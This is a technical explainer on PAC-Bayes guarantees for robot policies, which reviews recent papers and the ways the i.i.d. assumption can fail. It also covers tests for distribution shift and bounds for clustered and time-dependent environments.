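They first train a conditional variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses each demonstration into a list of five or ten numbers and another reconstructs the expert's actions from that list and the robot's observations. Then they freeze all the weights, so that each list defines a complete policy. The prior is a standard Gaussian over the lists. A budget of 31 is enough to move each of ten numbers by about two and a half standard deviations, although it would be tiny for a million weights.

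The second stage uses fresh environments to learn a posterior over the lists. Ren and colleagues estimate the training gradient from the costs of sampled policies, so they can train on the real cost without a smooth substitute. The demonstrations may come from a different distribution than these environments. Badly chosen demonstrations would make the prior worse but would not invalidate the bound.

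Collecting 200 to 300 demonstrations for each task took an hour to an hour and a half. The table shows success rates in simulation, with guarantees at 99% confidence.

| Task | Training environments | Prior, observed | Posterior, guaranteed | Posterior, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 500 | 84.2% | 86.1% | 92.9% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% |
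| Pushing boxes, easy | 2,000 | 84.2% | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 500 | 74.9% | 75.4% | 86.3% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 2,000 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| Indoor navigation | 500 | 65.4% | 72.3% | 79.1% |
| Indoor navigation | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% |

The mug result is the most impressive, but its i.i.d. assumption needs a closer look. Ren and colleagues started with 50 mug models, divided them among demonstrations, training and testing, and rescaled each one many times. The 500 training environments therefore contain fewer than 50 basic shapes, the same problem as with the twenty floor plans. Strictly, the 93.0% guarantee applies to new sizes, masses and positions of the training mugs. The test mugs had other shapes, so the observed 98.4% suggests that the limited variety in training mattered little here, but the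 bound did not guarantee this. In the navigation task, every environment is the same simulated apartment with one table and one chair in random positions, so that guarantee covers new furniture in the apartment but does not extend to other homes.

A real arm lifted 74 of 75 mugs. In three runs of 15 attempts with the easy boxes, it succeeded 80%, 87% and 93% of the time, so two runs fell below the guaranteed 88.8%. Runs that short would often fall below it even if the true success rate met the guarantee, which in any case applied only to the simulator. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics caused the shortfall.

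### Work from 2025 and 2026

According to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, roboticists use PAC-Bayes bounds both to certify policies and as training objectives. The two uses have diverged as policies have grown larger.

*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* bounds the cost of a single controller drawn from the posterior. Maurer's bound limits the average cost over the posterior, but a factory usually installs one controller and keeps using it. In the single-controller bound, ln[posterior(θ)/prior(θ)] for the drawn parameters θ replaces the KL divergence, and the probability of error covers the draw of θ as well as the data. The paper also proposes a data-driven prior to tighten the bound.

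*A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* removes the cap on the cost for one class of problems. Its example is a production line whose machines differ slightly. Each machine follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + noise, with matrices A and B that vary from machine to machine, and the controller is a matrix K with u = Kx. The cost is quadratic and has no maximum. With n trajectories per controller, the bound is

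true cost ≤ training cost + λb²/8n + [ KL(posterior, prior) + ln(|Γ|/δ) ]/λ,

where b measures how widely the cost can vary, and the engineer picks λ from a finite set Γ that she fixed beforehand. In a simulation with 25 controllers and 10 to 100 trajectories for each, the measured cost stayed below the bound throughout. In another, the learned controllers came close to the classical optimum for a known linear system, although they had no access to A and B.

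The disadvantage of removing the cap lies in b, which the engineer can calculate only from known limits on the entries of A and B and on the noise. If those limits allow unstable behaviour, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the third simulation, which has infinitely many controllers, learning reduced the average cost from about 1,270 under the prior to between 6 and 9. With the ranges and 20 time steps of that example, the published formula gives a bound above 10¹⁶. The confidence parameters there, 0.5 and 0.25, would also let a bound fail three times in four. The simulation is evidence that the learning works, but it provides no useful guarantee of performance.

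The constant b also seems to be too small as published. The proof treats the largest possible entry of A as a limit on how much A can multiply a vector's length, but a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 0.3 can multiply it by 0.6. Anyone who uses the theorem should recompute b. The training algorithm replaces b with an estimate from the data. That estimate is fine for choosing a posterior, but neither it nor the smooth substitute cost should be used in the final bound.

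For large policies, the bound is now used mainly as a training aid. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to diffusion policies, networks that produce a sequence of robot actions by removing random noise step by step. With 140 demonstrations of hanging a tool on a frame, the success rate rose from 40% to 74%. A version with random weights but no KL term reached 54%, so the term seems to help. On a task of moving an object between two arms, however, the success rate fell from 76% to 70%.

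None of these figures is a guarantee. The bound concerns the error in predicting noise, not success at the task, and Yeganegi and colleagues run the posterior's mean rather than a policy drawn from it. They also multiply the KL divergence by a factor between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. On five of their six tasks, factors above 10⁻⁵ made the policies worse, because the KL term then dominated and kept the posterior too close to the prior. This is the budget problem again: the policies that work are probably far too distant from the prior for the full bound to say anything useful. (Their real robot succeeded in 200 of 200 attempts, but these were twenty trajectories replayed ten times each.)

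*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) claims non-vacuous certificates for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, using a bound that allows for dependence between time steps.

### How mistakes show up

If the prior is chosen after looking at the data, the limit looks better but is no longer guaranteed, and nothing in the calculation shows the mistake. If the engineer sees which of her fifty controllers did best and then gives it all the prior probability, her limit falls from 0.130 to 0.121. With a network, the limit can be completely wrong. If a network has memorised the thousand training rooms and crashes everywhere else, a prior centred on its trained weights still makes the KL divergence close to zero, and the formula gives a collision rate of at most 0.9%.

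One way to check that the prior doesn't depend on the training environments is to run policies drawn from it in those environments and in fresh ones. The policies should perform about equally well on average in both sets, apart from chance differences. If they do much better in the training environments, information about those environments has leaked into the prior. This often happens through a small choice, such as tuning the prior's width until the bound looks good. Choosing the width from the training data is valid if the designer lists the candidate widths in advance and adds the logarithm of their number to the complexity term, which for twenty candidates is ln 20, or about 3.

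When a bound hardly changes as N grows, comparing it with the cost in fresh environments helps to explain why. For the vehicle with 10,000 training environments, the bound was 0.096 and the true cost was 0.083, so more data could lower the bound only slightly, and further improvement would require better steering rules. If the bound levels off well above the test cost, some part of it is not shrinking. The KL divergence may be growing as fast as N, because each new batch of training environments moves the posterior further from a poor prior.

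The small number of sampled policies may also have weakened the guarantee, since the margin from step 4 depends on that number, L, and not on the number of training objects, N. In the grasping experiment, if the training cost was again about 0.18, sampling only 1,000 policies raised it to about 0.23 before Maurer's bound added anything. No number of training objects could then have lifted the guarantee above 77%. With 100,000 samples, the guarantee would have been about 75.6% instead of 70.6%, but the experiment would have needed 200 million simulated grasps instead of 2 million. Majumdar and colleagues suspected that more samples would help and named the computation required as the obstacle.

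## Finding out how the assumption fails

An engineer can compute a bound whether or not the environments are i.i.d., so they have to check the assumption separately. Most of the evidence is in the records of how people collected the environments. Statistical tests can add to it, but some failures don't show up in the data.

### Five questions about the data

1. *How did each environment get into the training set?* Suppose the engineer drew her rooms at random but then deleted those in which the simulator crashed. If crashes are more common in cluttered rooms, her training set contains too little clutter, and the robot will meet more of it in use.

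2. *Which environments share a cause?* One building, day, camera, simulator setting or 3D model can affect many environments. The twenty floor plans were an example, and so were the mug models that Ren and colleagues rescaled.

3. *What does "new" mean in deployment?* The shared floor plans do no harm if the robot will face only new furniture on them, but they matter if it will face new floor plans. The same data can therefore be adequate for one use and badly clustered for another.

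4. *Did conditions change during the collection period?* Environments from the same afternoon may resemble one another because the wind was steady. This is dependence in time, and it fades, so flights a month apart may be practically independent. Drift is a lasting change, such as dust building up on a camera lens, and it means that later environments come from a different distribution than earlier ones.

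5. *Will the robot meet a kind of environment that nobody sampled?* Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, list 22 ways in which a robot's task can change, which makes a useful checklist. Some of the changes are invisible to a camera, such as a heavier object or a more slippery table. These seem easy to forget: of the fifteen earlier benchmarks, datasets and policies that Gao and colleagues compare, only two considered hidden properties of objects.

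The answers determine what kind of bound the engineer needs.

| Failure | Example | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered data | Fifty furniture arrangements on each floor plan | One that counts clusters, or adds a penalty for shared causes |
| Dependence in time | Similar wind on consecutive flights | One that assumes a rate at which the dependence fades |
| Drift | A lens that gets dirtier over months | One for independent draws from changing distributions, which limits the average cost over the collection period; a limit for today also needs an assumption about the speed of change |
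| Shift between training and test | Glass partitions in the customer's building | One that assumes a limit on the distance between the distributions, or uses data from the new environments |

The assumption can fail in several ways at once. If data from a thousand rooms on twenty floor plans are used to predict collisions in a building with glass walls, the prediction needs one correction for clustering by floor plan and another for the shift to glass walls.

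### Changes in inputs and changes in outcomes

Let x describe an environment and y be the cost of a given policy there, and let p and q be the training and test distributions. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the usual definitions of covariate shift and concept shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so q(x) ≠ p(x), but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, so q(y | x) = p(y | x). Concept shift is the reverse, with q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x) and q(x) = p(x).

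A building where narrow doorways are more common than in the training set causes a covariate shift. The polished floors caused a concept shift until the engineer added friction to the description, which made it a covariate shift. The type of shift therefore depends on what she records as well as on the building.

The two shifts require different data. Under covariate shift, scans of the new rooms may be enough for a bound, without any runs there, if the training set contains similar rooms. The engineer can then give more weight to the types of training room that are common in the building. Under concept shift, as with the polished floors, she needs runs in the new conditions or a limit on how much the costs can change.

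(The literature also describes prior probability shift, in which the outcomes change in frequency but the inputs that go with each outcome do not. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) restricts it to problems where the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. A collision doesn't cause the room it happens in, so this category is rarely useful for control.)

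The two definitions are inadequate when the robot meets a kind of environment that nobody sampled. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that concept shift is then not even well defined. If glass rooms have probability zero in training, the training distribution does not determine how often the robot collides in them, so there is no old relation to compare with the new one. They instead pair each test input with nearby training inputs and compare the outcomes within each pair. The resulting error bound assumes that the predictor and the loss vary smoothly. A collision loss jumps from 0 to 1, so the bound does not easily apply to the engineer's problem, and she would do better to run the robot in some glass rooms.

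### A classifier for old and new rooms

If the engineer has scans of some rooms in the customer's building, she can test for a change in inputs. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure. With 200 rooms from each source, it goes as follows:

1. Label the training rooms 0 and the building's rooms 1.
2. Shuffle all 400 and split them into two halves.
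3. Train a classifier on one half to predict the label.
4. Count how many of the other 200 rooms it labels correctly.
5. Compare the count with what coin tossing would produce.

If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than chance and will label 117 or more rooms correctly only about 1% of the time. A count of 117 is therefore good evidence of a shift.

A lower count is weak evidence that there is no shift. In the building where one room in ten has glass walls, the shift raised the collision rate from 13% to 22%, but even the best possible classifier would be right only 55% of the time, because the other nine rooms look like training rooms. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test on 200 rooms would detect this shift about 18% of the time, and a test on 2,000 rooms about 98%.

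The engineer can learn more by looking at individual rooms. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) ranks inputs by how confidently the classifier assigns them to the new source, then checks how well the original model does on those at the top. It suggests doing this after a significant test, but the ranking is worth checking even when the test isn't significant. Here the glass rooms would be at the top, and a few runs would show that the robot always collides in them.

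The test can detect only shifts that show up in the description of each room. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if a compressed description maps many inputs to the same output, it can hide a real shift. Camera images also don't show that an object is heavier, so a test on images misses the hidden changes on Gao and colleagues' list.

Clustering can cause the opposite error, where the test detects a shift that does not exist. Suppose the training rooms use twenty floor plans and the building's rooms use twenty others, all drawn from the same distribution. After a random split, each floor plan appears in both halves, so the classifier can memorise the floor plans and label nearly every room correctly. The test assumes that examples within each source are independent, but rooms that share a floor plan are not. To avoid the error, the engineer should keep all rooms with the same floor plan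 in the same half and count floor plans instead of rooms. The engineer should therefore ask about shared causes before running any test.

Detecting a concept shift requires outcomes as well as scans. The test in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) gives a classifier each room's description and the result of a run there, and reweights one sample so that both have the same mix of rooms. If the relation between room and result has not changed, any classifier's expected accuracy is then exactly 1/2. In practice the engineer has to estimate the weights, which requires the two sets of rooms to overlap.

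Many detectable shifts are harmless. A classifier may separate the two sets of rooms by the colour of the carpet, which a robot's depth sensor doesn't detect. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) therefore tests costs instead of inputs, to find only shifts that raise the policy's expected cost. Suppose the PAC-Bayes bound limits the collision rate to 13%, and the robot then collides in 6 of its first 15 rooms in the building. If the true rate were 13% or less, the probability of six or more collisions would be at most 0.8%. Adding the 1% chance that the bound is wrong, the engineer can conclude that the building is worse than the training distribution, with a risk of error below 2%. This test also catches hidden changes, such as a change in friction, but only after the robot has had several collisions.

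### Betting against the i.i.d. hypothesis

The classifier compares two finished batches, but a robot in use meets environments one at a time, and nobody knows when a change will come. If the engineer repeats an ordinary test after every environment, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Conformal martingales avoid this problem by treating the test as a betting game. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses them to decide when a prediction algorithm needs retraining.

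The procedure starts with a score for how unusual each room is, such as its distance from the most similar room in a reference set that the engineer put aside beforehand. After n rooms, the conformal p-value is

p(n) = [ number of scores below the newest + θ × number of scores equal to it ] / n,

where θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and the newest score counts as equal to itself. If the rooms are i.i.d., the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

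The engineer begins with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Each new room multiplies her capital by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where she picks ε between −1 and 1 before she sees p. With ε = 1 she wins when p is large, which means that the room is unusual. The average multiplier for a uniform p is exactly 1, so if the rooms are i.i.d. the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts a fair game with 1 and cannot go into debt has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. An alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of being false over the whole life of the robot, even if she checks after every room. If the rooms do change and the p-values are now around 0.9, each bet with ε = 1 multiplies her capital by 1.4, and a capital of 1 passes 100 after fourteen rooms.

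The bettor has to bet on the p-values alone. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), if the bets may depend on the full data, a game is fair under the hypothesis only if the capital almost surely never changes.

Vovk and colleagues tried the method on measurements of wines, with a sudden switch from white to red. With the distance score and an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 29 red wines. With scores based on the error of a model that predicts the wine's quality, the delay was between 55 and 156, depending on the model. The advantage of these slower scores is that a model that still predicts well after the change doesn't set off the alarm.

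The detector is slow to react to a change that follows a long period without one, because its capital tends to shrink when nothing changes. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median capital after a million observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, and reaching 100 from there takes a very long run of successful bets. They therefore switch to CUSUM, which raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a large factor from its lowest point. This changes the guarantee. With a factor of c, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations, but a false alarm will eventually occur.

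The same game can reveal drift within a training set. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) ran it on images from 300 robot-arm demonstrations in which the colours of the table and bowl changed twice. The capital rose sharply soon after the first change. He also builds a training method on this detector. The test depends on the order in which the data were collected, but many training pipelines shuffle the data. Any shuffled dataset passes, because every order is then equally likely, so the engineer should save the original order.

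No test detects every failure of the i.i.d. assumption. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a series of coin tosses in which only the first coin has a different bias. The series is not i.i.d., but no amount of later data can reliably show it. The paper also presents a test for a narrower class of failures, in which each result in a sequence of 0s and 1s depends on the one before. An engineer could apply this test to her record of collisions to look for dependence in time.

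### A thousand rooms in one factory

A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability, so the order carries no information. I.i.d. sequences are exchangeable, but so are some sequences whose members share a hidden cause. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, which means it can be generated by picking a distribution at random and then drawing all the data independently from it.

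Suppose that half of all factories have matt machinery and half have polished machinery, and that a controller collides in 10% of rooms in the matt factories and 40% in the polished ones. The engineer picks a factory at random, gets a matt one, and samples a thousand rooms there. The controller collides in 80 of them, so the upper bound on its collision rate is 13%. The company then sends the robot to another factory, where the rate is 40% with probability one half.

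Before she picks a factory, the rooms are not independent. The average collision rate is 25%, but a collision in one room is evidence of polished machinery, which raises the probability of a collision in the next room to 34%. She can't detect this dependence from inside one factory because the machinery is the same in every room, so her data look exactly like a thousand independent draws with a collision rate of 10%.

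A better test would not help. If a test raises a false alarm on i.i.d. data with probability at most 1%, it raises an alarm in a matt factory at most 1% of the time, because the rooms there are i.i.d. The same is true of a polished factory. The average over all factories is therefore also at most 1%, so the test almost never detects the hidden cause. Ramdas and colleagues state this for sequential tests in general, and call testing i.i.d. against exchangeable data "futile".

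By the same averaging argument, a bound that fails with probability at most 1% in each factory fails with probability at most 1% overall, as long as the engineer uses it only for the factory where she collected the rooms. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, use this to show that a guarantee for exchangeable data needs no more samples than one for i.i.d. data. They argue that a learner should care only about the component it is "stuck" in, because the others are inaccessible. That is reasonable for a weather forecaster, who has only one planet to predict, but not for a company that sells robots to many factories, since its robots will encounter other components.

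For a guarantee about a new factory, each factory counts as one data point, and N is 1. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality then adds 1.52 to the training cost even for a single controller fixed in advance, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing that margin to 0.1 would take 231 factories, however many rooms she sampled in each. *Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data*, an undated research note, models data sources in this way and compares collecting more data from each source with adding sources. In this example, the variance of a factory's observed collision rate falls from 0.19 with one room to 0.039 with ten, but only to 0.023 with a thousand, because the difference between matt and polished factories remains. A thousand rooms spread over a hundred factories would estimate the average rate of 25% with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 for a thousand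 rooms in one factory.

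## Bounds for training environments that depend on one another

Most training sets lie between a thousand unrelated rooms and a thousand rooms in one factory. Suppose the engineer picks fifty buildings at random and scans twenty rooms in each. Rooms in the same building resemble one another, but the buildings are independent. The best of her fifty controllers again collides in 80 of the thousand rooms.

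As with the twenty floor plans, she can count each building as one data point and use its collision rate. With N = 50, the complexity term in Maurer's bound is 11.17/50 = 0.223. The upper limit on the collision rate in the rooms of a new building is then about 37%, compared with 13% for a thousand independent rooms. With five rooms in each of 200 buildings and the same 80 collisions, the limit would be about 21%.

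### Colouring the rooms

Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, give a more general method that also works when the data do not fall into separate clusters. They start from a dependency graph, with one node for each environment and an edge between any two that depend on each other. They colour the nodes so that no edge joins two of the same colour, which means that environments sharing a colour are independent.

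In the example, the twenty rooms of a building all depend on one another, so they need twenty different colours. Twenty colours are enough for all the buildings, because the first room listed for each building can get the first colour, the second room the second colour, and so on. Each colour then contains fifty independent rooms, one from each building.

The smallest possible number of colours is the chromatic number of the graph. The bound uses a slightly smaller quantity, the fractional chromatic number χ*, which lets an environment divide its membership among several groups. For example, if five rooms surround a courtyard and each depends on its two neighbours, they need three colours. There are five ways to pick two rooms that are not neighbours, and every room belongs to two of these pairs. If each pair gets a weight of ½, every room has a total weight of 1 and the pairs together weigh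 2.5, so χ* = 2.5.

For costs of 0 or 1 and identically distributed environments, the bound is

kl(training cost, true cost) ≤ (χ*/N) · [ KL(posterior, prior) + ln( (N + χ*) / (δχ*) ) ].

With N = 1,000 and χ* = 20, the right-hand side is (3.91 + 8.54)/50 = 0.249, and the limit on the collision rate is about 39%.

Only the concentration inequality in the proof changes. For a controller fixed in advance, each colour provides fifty independent rooms, so the expected value of exp(50 · kl) for that colour is at most 51. The expected mean over the twenty colours is also at most 51, however strongly the colours depend on each other, because expectations add even without independence. Since kl is convex, the same bound holds when the twenty colours' costs are averaged into the training cost for all thousand rooms. The dependence weakens the result only by reducing the exponent from 1,000 to 50.

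The difference between 37% and 39% comes from the older i.i.d. bound that Ralaivola and colleagues use, not from colouring. Their bound has ln((N + 1)/δ) where Maurer's has ln(2√N/δ), and with fifty data points their i.i.d. formula also gives 0.249. As stated, their i.i.d. bound covers only costs of 0 or 1, so unlike Maurer's it doesn't apply to a building's average cost. Using Maurer's inequality in the colour-by-colour step lowers the coloured bound to 37% too. For separate clusters of equal size, then, the engineer gains nothing by colouring and may as well average.

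### When the clusters overlap

Colouring helps when there are no separate clusters to average over. Suppose the engineer combines each of twenty floor plans with each of fifty sets of furniture to build a thousand rooms. The averages for the floor plans are no longer independent, because every floor plan is used with the same fifty sets of furniture. Each room now depends on every other room that has the same floor plan or the same furniture.

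Ralaivola and colleagues solve this problem for ranking, where each data point is a pair of one positive and one negative example. They show that χ* equals the number of positive or negative examples, whichever is larger, which is 50 here. The thousand rooms therefore count as 1,000/50 = 20 independent ones, and the limit is about 59%, or 57% with Maurer's inequality.

The bounds also cover pairs drawn from a single pool. If a robot has to stack one object on another, 100 objects give 9,900 ordered pairs to practise on. In the bound, these count as 50 independent pairs, the number that can be formed without using any object twice.

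Computing χ* exactly is hard for large graphs, but any valid colouring gives a valid bound, and using more colours only makes the bound looser. The number of colours needed is never more than one plus the largest number of edges at any node.

A few details can make the result wrong or needlessly weak:

- Ralaivola and colleagues define the graph by pairs, but the proof needs each colour to be independent as a whole. Suppose that coin tosses decide whether rooms A and B have glass walls, and that room C has them exactly when A and B differ. Any two of these rooms are independent, yet the first two determine the third. Balanced experimental designs often have this structure, so an engineer who used one should not read the graph off a table of pairwise correlations.

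- The largest cluster dominates. If one building contributes 200 rooms and forty others contribute twenty each, χ* is 200 and the thousand rooms are worth five. By discarding 180 rooms of the large building at random, the engineer gets 820/20 = 41. Even a single dependent pair among a thousand otherwise independent rooms halves the effective sample size, and leaving out one of the two rooms restores it. She has to decide what to leave out before looking at the results. If she wants to pick the one room to drop afterwards, she has to add ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the bracket.

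- The rooms need the same distribution. If the first room on every list is a lobby, the first colour contains only lobbies. Ralaivola and colleagues have a second version for this case, which also allows any cost between 0 and 1. It limits the average cost over the different distributions, and in the building example the limit is about 44%.

The main weakness is that an edge shows only whether two results are dependent, not how strongly. If the results in any two rooms of the same building have a correlation of only 0.05, the observed collision rate varies about as much as it would with 513 independent rooms, but the bound is only as tight as it would be with fifty. Ralaivola and colleagues acknowledge this and name weak dependence as a problem for further work.

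### Dependence that fades with time

When data are collected in sequence, every environment depends a little on every earlier one. A graph with an edge for each dependence, however weak, connects all the nodes, so χ* equals N and the graph is useless. Bounds for sequential data instead use the rate at which the dependence fades.

Suppose the engineer trains a drone in a simulator on a thousand consecutive stretches of one long wind recording, with new obstacles in each stretch. From one stretch to the next, the wind stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes to a fresh random value. She again has fifty controllers, and the best one crashes in 80 stretches.

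The sequence is stationary, meaning its statistical properties do not change over time. Its β-mixing coefficient β(k) measures how much knowing the past changes the probabilities of events at least k steps ahead. For each past, some event's probability changes the most, and β(k) is the average of this largest change over all pasts. The φ-mixing coefficient φ(k) uses the worst past instead of the average, so it is never smaller than β(k). A sequence is β-mixing or φ-mixing if the corresponding coefficient falls to zero as k grows. In the wind example, the past is irrelevant once the wind has changed, so both coefficients are at most 0.9ᵏ.

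The standard way to use β(k) is a blocking argument that Ralaivola and colleagues take from earlier work by Yu:

1. Cut the sequence into 2μ blocks of a consecutive environments each, so that N = 2μa.
2. Take every other block. The gaps between these blocks are a steps long, so the blocks are almost independent.
3. Replace them with blocks that really are independent. This changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a).
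4. Apply the coloured bound. The independent blocks are like μ buildings with a rooms each, so χ* = a.
5. Do the same for the blocks left out in step 2, and combine the two results.

The result is

kl(training cost, true cost) ≤ (1/μ) · [ KL(posterior, prior) + ln( 2(μ + 1) / (δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a)) ) ].

The blocks must be long enough to keep the denominator positive. For the thousand stretches of wind at 99% confidence, the shortest such length that divides the data evenly is 100. Then μ is 5 and the limit on the crash rate is 93%. With 10,000 stretches and the same crash rate in training, μ is 50 and the limit is 40%.

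A cruder method gives a tighter bound here. The engineer keeps every hundredth stretch, applies Maurer's bound to those, and adds (number kept − 1) × β(100) to the probability that the bound fails. Out of 1,000 stretches she keeps ten, and if the drone crashed in one of them, the limit is 77%. Out of 10,000 she keeps a hundred, and with eight crashes the limit is 27%. She can still use all the data to choose the controller, because Maurer's bound holds for every posterior at once. Blocking measures the training cost more reliably because it uses all the data, but the bound does not become tighter as a result, and splitting the blocks into two sets halves the sample size in the bound.

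Ralaivola and colleagues also prove a bound for φ-mixing sequences that doesn't use blocks. In effect, it divides N by 4(1 + 2Σφ(k))², where the sum runs over all k. In the wind example, this divisor can be as large as 1,444, so 10,000 stretches could count as only about seven.

### A game with delayed results

Mixing coefficients depend on every event that the past might help to predict, including events that don't affect the drone. If the wind is easy to predict but hardly affects the crash rate, the coefficients are as large as they would be if it affected the crash rate strongly.

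Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, need only a limit on expected costs. For any fixed policy, the expected current cost given everything that happened up to d steps ago may be below the true cost by at most g(d), where g(d) shrinks as d grows. The limit is one-sided because only environments that are easier than average make a policy look too good.

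Their proof uses an imaginary game. Before each stretch, a player chooses a probability distribution over the controllers. When the stretch arrives, the player pays the cost of each controller in that stretch minus its true cost, averaged over the chosen distribution. A negative payment is a win. The player's regret is the total amount paid, minus what the player would have paid by using the engineer's posterior in every round. It follows by simple algebra that

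true cost − training cost = regret/N + average winnings.

Nobody could actually play this game, because the player would need to know the true costs. The argument only requires that a strategy exists that has small regret and cannot win much.

With independent data, no strategy can win on average, because past data don't help predict the next stretch of data. The exponential weights strategy has regret at most KL(posterior, prior)/η + ηN/2, where η is a number fixed in advance. Together, these facts give a PAC-Bayes bound for i.i.d. data.

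With dependent data, the player can win by watching the wind and picking controllers that do well in it. Abélès and colleagues prevent this by delaying the results, so that the player sees only those from at least d steps ago. The advantage is then at most g(d) per round. The delay also makes the regret larger, because in effect d separate players take turns and each learns from only N/d rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

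true cost ≤ training cost + d·KL(posterior, prior)/(ηN) + η/2 + g(d) + √( 2d ln(1/δ)/N ).

A longer delay reduces g(d) but increases the other terms. If g(d) falls exponentially, as Ce^(−d/τ), the best delay is roughly τ ln N, and the effective sample size is about N/(τ ln N). If g(d) falls more slowly, as 1/dʳ, the margin is proportional to N^(−r/(1+2r)). For r = 1 this is N^(−1/3), so halving the margin takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for i.i.d. data.

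Suppose the engineer knows that no controller's crash rate in any wind is more than 5 percentage points below its overall rate. Then g(d) is at most 0.05 × 0.9ᵈ. With a thousand stretches, d = 1 and the best η, the limit is 31%, compared with 93% from the blocking argument. Without this knowledge, g(d) can be as large as 0.9ᵈ and the limit is about 100%. She therefore needs a reason to believe the 5-point figure, such as physical constraints on what the wind can do to the drone.

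The formula is loose even without dependence. For a thousand independent stretches, it gives 26%, while Maurer's bound gives 13%. Abélès and colleagues note that Ralaivola and colleagues' kl bound may improve faster with more data when the training cost is close to zero.

The reduction from control to supervised learning requires a policy to return to its initial state after each run. Their method also relaxes this requirement, letting a policy carry memory from one environment to the next as long as the influence of old environments on its cost fades at a known rate. A controller that keeps a running estimate of the wind could meet this condition, but one that permanently changes its behaviour after its first crash could not. The method still requires the environments themselves to mix.

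### Estimating the dependence

All these limits rely on numbers such as β(100) that nobody knows for real wind. Karagulyan and Alquier estimate the dependence from the data instead. They assume that the environments form a stationary Markov chain, so that the next one depends on the present one and not on anything earlier, and that the result of a run depends only on the current environment. (A robot's state within a single run also follows a chain of this kind, which raises separate problems.)

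Their measure of dependence is the pseudo-spectral gap γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the influence of the chain's past states fades faster. Let P be the chain's transition matrix and P* the matrix of the same chain run backwards in time. Then γ is the largest value of (1 − λₖ)/k over k = 1, 2, …, where λₖ is the second-largest eigenvalue of (P*)ᵏPᵏ (the largest is always 1). For the wind, the largest value occurs at k = 1, so γ = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

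For costs between 0 and 1 and any λ below N/10 that the engineer fixes beforehand, the bound is

true cost ≤ training cost + 2λ(1 + 1/(Nγ))/(N − 10λ) + [ KL(posterior, prior) + ln(1/δ) ]/(λγ).

Karagulyan and Alquier call Nγ an "effective sample size". By this measure, a thousand stretches of wind count as 190, far more than the five blocks. However, the bound's constants are also larger. For large N, the margin is about four times what an i.i.d. bound would give for Nγ independent environments, so the equivalent number of i.i.d. environments is closer to Nγ/16, or 12.

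The table applies the methods to the same wind, with fifty controllers, a training cost of 0.08 and 99% confidence. It assumes that the engineer knows β(k) or γ exactly, but it does not assume that the wind has a small effect.

| Method | Limit with 1,000 stretches | Limit with 10,000 stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer's bound, if the stretches were independent | 0.13 | 0.095 |
| Maurer's bound on every hundredth stretch | 0.77 | 0.27 |
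| Blocking | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Game with delayed results | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Markov chain bound | above 1 | 0.31 |

When the chain has finitely many states, Karagulyan and Alquier estimate P by counting the observed transitions, then compute γ from that estimate. They tested this on simulated chains with 4 to 100 states and 10 to 10,000 observations, where they could also calculate the true γ. The learner's task was to choose the best of several threshold rules for predicting a yes-or-no label. With few observations, the bound was vacuous whether it used the true γ or the estimate. With many observations, both versions were informative and nearly equal, except when the influence of past states faded very slowly. Most of their plots show a single simulated sequence per setting, and they used no real data.

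This only partly answers the objection that the dependence is unknown. The engineer can calculate the limit from her data, but the probability that it is correct still depends on the true γ and on how often the chain visits its rarest state. She must also assume that γ is not too small for her sample size, an assumption that i.i.d. bounds do not need. With the settings in the experiments, γ must be at least 0.40 for 10,000 observations. The wind's γ is only 0.19, although another setting of the same parameter would allow it. Still, a rough minimum for γ is easier to defend than an exact value, and the estimate avoids the waste of always planning for the worst case.

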